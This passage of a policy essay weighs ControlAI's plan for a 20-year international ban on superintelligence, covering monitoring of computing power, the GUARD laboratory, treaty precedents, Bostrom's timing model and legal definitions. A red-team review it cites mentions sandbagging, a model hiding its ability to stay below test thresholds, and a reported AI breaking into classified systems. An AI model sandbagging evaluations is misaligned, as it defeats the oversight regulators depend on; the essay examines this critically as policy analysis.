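Phase 1 is meant to keep the ban working despite international politics. Miotti wants an International AI Safety Commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would track stocks of computing power, roughly as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. It would also check that each country was licensing and policing its own developers, and let countries monitor one another. Miotti admits that the nuclear comparison has limits, because a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody uses it, while companies are building AI to act on its own.

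He would also stop powerful models from spreading. This includes a ban on publishing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall the copies. He argues that this would mean less surveillance in the long run, because a few large sites are easier to watch than every home.

The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint laboratory along the lines of the physics centre CERN, with security to match a national weapons programme. It could do more advanced work than private companies, but it would aim for powerful AI tools and not superintelligence. In return for signing, countries would share in the benefits of any system that GUARD had shown to be safe.

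The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether a country such as Nigeria would receive GUARD's discoveries, since an AI that designs medicines might also design pathogens. Miotti conceded that GUARD might have to release some results only to member governments. This weakens the offer somewhat, because a country would have to accept limits on its own AI now in exchange for discoveries that GUARD might later judge too dangerous to share widely.

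In Phase 2, scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence and predict what a system can do before anyone builds it. Miotti compares this to the invention of the thermometer, which let people take exact readings instead of feeling water with their hands. He also wants developers to specify what an AI must never do and, where possible, prove mathematically that it won't, as engineers already do for some military and nuclear software. Docker objected that practical inventions such as the steam engine usually come before the theory. Miotti answered that people can learn from a factory explosion or a plane crash, but not from an accident that kills everybody. His reply is strong if the danger is as great as he thinks, but it doesn't show that the science can be finished in 20 years.

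### Testing the text

One forum reader checked the claims in the plan's introduction and found good support for about half of them. The claim that AI can already rival humanity rested on a 2023 article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, and the estimate that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars had no source. Another commenter noticed that the plan described companies as certain that superintelligence would come, while the cited pieces used phrases such as "could arrive". These complaints are fair, but they weaken the plan's account of the danger more than its proposed rules.

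In June 2025, Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons, ran a sprint in which participants looked for flaws in the paper's policies. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces Apart's page for the entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T. He reviewed all six policies and found vague definitions, technically unsound rules about AI capabilities, an unfair licensing system and too little planning for unlikely disasters. He proposed monitoring chips from the moment of manufacture and pausing all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but wrote that even this would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. Apart's reviewer highlighted the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This is a particular problem for Miotti's remote-worker test, because a system that could hide its ability might stay below the limit.

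The reviewer also noted that countries lack incentives to join the treaty in Phase 0. GUARD's benefits arrive only in Phase 1, so countries would have to give something up first. Another entry in the sprint pointed out that a laboratory could exploit a loophole in the licences by training several models just below the threshold, getting each one approved and then merging them.

### How long would the ban last?

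The ban would last at least 20 years. Miotti calls the figure a "forcing function", meaning that it makes policymakers ask whether their measures would prevent superintelligence for that long. He chose 20 years because governments are slow to build institutions and tend to underestimate how long things take. The plan does not make superintelligence legal after the 20 years, and Phase 2 aims for AI that is powerful but not superintelligent.

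Miotti has not settled what should come next. On the podcast he said that humanity cannot risk superintelligence until it knows how to control it, which suggests that the ban could end one day. He also called the dream of superintelligence sometimes utopian, since no technology can satisfy people who want incompatible things. His later doubts about whether to look for a safe way to build it don't settle the question either. Winga talks of buying time, which makes the ban sound more temporary, but he hasn't said what would make it safe to lift.

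The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, is clearer about this. It calls for a prohibition that governments would lift only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably. It sets no end date, so the ban could last five years or forever. MIRI's treaty also aims to stop the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies that creating it might be acceptable later.

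David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, would design the agreement so that it could change. He thinks the Phase 0 rules are as good a starting point as any he has seen. If the science of intelligence went well, he would consider letting a single global body develop superintelligence, and if it went badly, he would halt all major improvements in AI. *A Narrow Path* has no equivalent rule for deciding when to end its ban on superintelligence, so the ban is indefinite until someone writes one.

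## What are the objections to a ban, and how strong are they?

In Washington, the usual argument against restricting AI is that China would carry on regardless. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, tweeted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every country may be better off if all obey a ban, but each could gain by cheating, so the work moves into secret programmes.

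### Would China build it anyway?

Winga told CryptoSlate that AI companies promote the race with China to avoid regulation, and that the Chinese "only really started racing after the West told them they should be racing." The second claim is at best half right. In July 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, five years before ChatGPT and US restrictions on exports of advanced chips. Western companies were ahead, and DeepMind's victories at Go had made a deep impression in China, but the government had its own reasons for wanting the technology.

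The claim is easier to defend if Winga meant superintelligence in particular. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told Congress that the United States is in two races with China, one for commercial and military advantage and one to superintelligence. China's 2017 plan belongs to the first race. So does Trump's AI Action Plan, which Winga cites as an example of governments racing. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's plan, said in a late 2025 podcast debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, that the plan leaves out the term "superintelligence" because people mean such different things by it.

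Some Chinese companies have since joined the second race. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* concedes that leading internet companies such as Alibaba openly pursue superintelligence and concludes that stopping American companies would not be enough.

Beijing's position is less clear. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that AI will "always remain under human control", and reports that a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering" after an essay by Dario Amodei. But in November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Earlier that month, China's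 planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

Prominent Chinese experts have gone further. At an event hosted by Bernie Sanders, Zeng Yi agreed that uncontrolled AI threatens humanity and said that he and Xue Lan, another Chinese academic, supported the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. The head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese lab, also signed it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's host. Their support doesn't commit Beijing to a ban, but it weakens the claim that China would never negotiate.

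Winga's other reply is that no country can win the race. If whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, a country gains nothing by cheating on a ban, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. But this works only if governments believe they would lose control. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 20% may also see an 80% chance of unmatched power. If he expects the other side to take that risk anyway, holding back would not protect his country from it.

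So campaigners would have to persuade Beijing as well as Washington, and ControlAI is poorly placed to influence Beijing. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour prioritise the G7 because its members are the most powerful countries they feel confident of influencing democratically. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) suggests using export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deal with countries that stay outside an agreement. The United States already uses export controls to slow Chinese AI companies, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's aggressive approach could upend progress towards a global safety framework.

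### What earlier treaties stopped

Winga's three precedents have very different records. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring any. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Still, nine is far fewer than the 15 to 25 nuclear powers that President Kennedy feared there might be by the 1970s.

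Miotti adds that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. Deterrence is probably much of the reason, and it depended on some countries keeping their bombs.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer match because it bans a whole class of weapons for everyone. It has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded an enormous germ-weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat for over a decade.

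No binding global treaty covers human cloning. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and dozens of countries have their own laws. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but a country that did would gain little money and no military power.

These cases support Winga's point about buying time, since governments did slow the spread of nuclear weapons for decades. They give less support to ControlAI's aim of stopping everyone, everywhere, from building superintelligence. The nuclear order survived North Korea's bomb, but if Winga is right about superintelligence, a single successful violation could be fatal. The Soviet case also shows that signing a treaty means little without inspections, which is a good reason for the monitoring that "A Narrow Path" proposes.

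### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that went well could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. CryptoSlate's interviewer compared building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without the operation.

A rough calculation shows why this objection is serious. At that rate, about 62 million people die each year, or 1.2 billion over a 20-year ban. Winga quotes a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll among 8.2 billion people would be 0.8 to 2 billion. The two tolls are equal when the risk is about 15%.

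The sum is only an illustration. It assumes that superintelligence would end all those deaths at once, which favours building it, and that 20 years of delay would remove the danger completely, which favours the ban. If the delay only cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it would save about 0.8 billion lives in expectation, fewer than the 1.2 billion lost by waiting. The sum also leaves out people not yet born, who would never live if humanity went extinct.

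Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths, which makes haste look much better. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching now, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, gives a longer expected life than never launching if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

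The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it does not settle whether a ban that might end is worthwhile. When Bostrom allows for a delay in which safety research reduces the risk, the best wait is usually less than ten years. It is longer when the risk starts very high and research is slow, and if the risk is extreme and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in his model is never to launch. In many cases he would build a capable system quickly, which ControlAI's plan would forbid, and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system.

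His model probably overstates the case for haste, even on its own terms. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. That rate fits the average remaining lifespan, but it implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times what his own daily figure implies. Most people are young enough to wait several years at little risk, so a model with realistic ages would show less harm from short delays.

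Bostrom also considers only the interests of people already alive. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, apparently his own, he says he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". In 2003 he published work showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay reduces the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's new paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

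Winga answers that people can have much of the benefit without superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who debated Ball, cites AlphaFold, which helps with drug discovery, and self-driving cars, which he thinks could save more than a million lives a year. If such tools prevented half of all deaths during a ban, half as many deaths would count against the ban in the rough calculation, and the break-even risk would fall to about 7.5%.

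Bostrom's paper gives this answer some support. He says that if effective anti-ageing treatments were coming without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for it, perhaps 50 years. But he doubts the treatments would arrive quickly, because they would need long trials. Winga's answer also depends on how much other AI a ban would spare, and it might spare little if regulators strictly enforced the rule against "unbounded" systems.

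### Can a law define superintelligence?

Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, doubts that anyone can write the ban. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have solved the open problems in mathematics, sped up science, including AI research, and become a better lawyer and programmer than any of his listeners. He thought this system would not pose the dangers Tegmark fears, but that the ban's legal definition of superintelligence would probably cover it. In practice, he said, lawmakers would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because GPT-7 sounded too scary.

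The American bill that followed in September 2026 supports this objection. Sanders and Casar set the threshold at human-level performance, so it would ban Ball's imagined system however safe it was. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

Alex Sobel's British bill handles the problem better. Pinsent Masons reports that it defines the banned systems by their ability to seriously damage national security by neutralising, displacing or getting around the human authorities, so a system would not be banned just for excelling at mathematics. But somebody would still have to judge what a system could do, and the definition might cover more systems than its drafters intend. Miotti writes that the head of America's National Security Agency said Anthropic's Mythos had broken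 into almost all of its classified systems within hours. A lawyer could argue that Mythos already meets the British definition.

Tegmark thinks the law can avoid the word "superintelligence". Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a system was safe enough, as drug makers do. He said that a nuclear operator has to show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years, and that the developer of a very powerful AI would have to show that it could keep the system under control. He also said that thalidomide had maimed more than 100,000 American babies, but the worldwide total was probably around 10,000. The true history helps his argument, because very few of those babies were in the United States, where the regulator had refused to approve the drug.

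Ball replied that aviation regulators do not require proof that a plane will never crash. They check specific things, such as the metal in a turbine blade, and nobody has an equivalent list for a general-purpose AI. He also pointed out that Tegmark had hardly defended the ban itself. That is fair, although a safety standard that no developer can meet would amount to a ban until one did.

### Who would hold the power?

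Ball's second worry is that a board of interest groups with such authority could block a useful model because it threatened jobs. He would not be concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model would take over the world, because he expects the justices would let nearly everything through. Tegmark accepted that the approval process could get "very political" and said he would happily start by requiring only a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government.

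Ball also thinks researchers would have to build large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, which would create a monopoly or a "global governmental cartel". His worst fear is a state in which a few people control the technology and most others have little power over their own lives. GUARD, the joint laboratory in ControlAI's plan, is uncomfortably close to the approved group he describes, although it would not aim for superintelligence.

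When the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast raised the danger of authoritarian control, Miotti replied that the law already stops people from building a nuclear or biological weapon in their backyard, and that nobody calls this totalitarian. He accepted that the world has to give up some freedom to build in exchange for safety.

The comparison with enriched uranium works well for a ban that can be enforced by monitoring a few thousand large data centres. It gets weaker as algorithms improve, and Miotti himself warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. Ordinary people have uses for chips but not for enriched uranium, so a government determined to keep the ban working would then have to watch far more people.

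Leaving superintelligence legal would not avoid concentrated power either, since a company or state that controlled one would have more power than any regulator. Liron Shapira, who hosted the debate, attributed the disagreement to different estimates of the risk. Ball gave a 0.01% chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. These estimates affect how much government power seems worth accepting, but Ball's worry about who runs the approved laboratory would remain even if he accepted Tegmark's estimate.

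### Could a ban pass?

ControlAI responds to doubts that a ban is politically achievable by saying that hardly anyone has tried. *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes writing policies against superintelligence, then explaining them to every relevant person in the democratic process and asking each for a public position. In a British pilot lasting less than three months, more than a third of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed backed its campaign.

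By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and counted over 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment, ranks the British work among the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns its researchers found in recent British politics. About three full-time advisers did that work, starting with no contacts in December 2024. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

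The *Campaign Statement* that ControlAI's British supporters signed warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not a ban. The signatories also include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The German version does call for a prohibition, but it mistakenly asks Canada to negotiate one, and it lists a single supporter.

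*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter that is a better measure of support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in 20 of the total, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, and that the American bill conflicts with the policies of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

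Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. These are guesses, because the group can count briefings and signatures but nobody knows how many it takes to produce a treaty. Miotti and colleagues think the campaign can be cheap because almost nobody wants to die, so it faces less opposition than most causes. But they also say a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and people who stand to lose those will fight for them.

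Public opinion is more favourable to a ban. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to come from a Future of Life Institute poll in which only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. A more useful figure from the same poll is the 64% who wanted superhuman AI either never built or held back until it was proven safe. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 also found that 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but people can believe that without wanting a ban.

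Governments and companies have agreed to much milder measures than a ban. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Reuters reported in December that they had promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down without a treaty, but it is far shorter than a 20-year ban.

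Winga slightly overstated the case in 2025 when he said that no country had officially stated that extinction risk is a threat and must be addressed. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the experts' warning about extinction in an official speech, and he set up a safety institute to study such risks, though he told people not to lose sleep over them. But Winga seems to be right that no country had made a formal declaration. In July 2026, according to Fortune, British lawmakers were still campaigning for their government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. The Qiushi essay is an important signal, but it appeared in a party journal and is not a government declaration.

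### What critics would do instead

Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty that would let developers train models above a set amount of computing power if they submitted to audits. An international network of safety institutes could halt the work if the danger became unacceptable. The treaty would leave more AI legal than ControlAI's plan would, but it relies on auditors recognising danger in time.

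Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Deterrence would not require a treaty, but a country that misread a rival's project could start a war.

In July 2026, as Axios reported, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, with AI companies publishing everything except their model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, said the extra time would let society prepare and solve more of the problems. Unlike ControlAI, the group accepts that superintelligence will come eventually, but under its plan the two governments would still have to let each other check what their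 companies were building.
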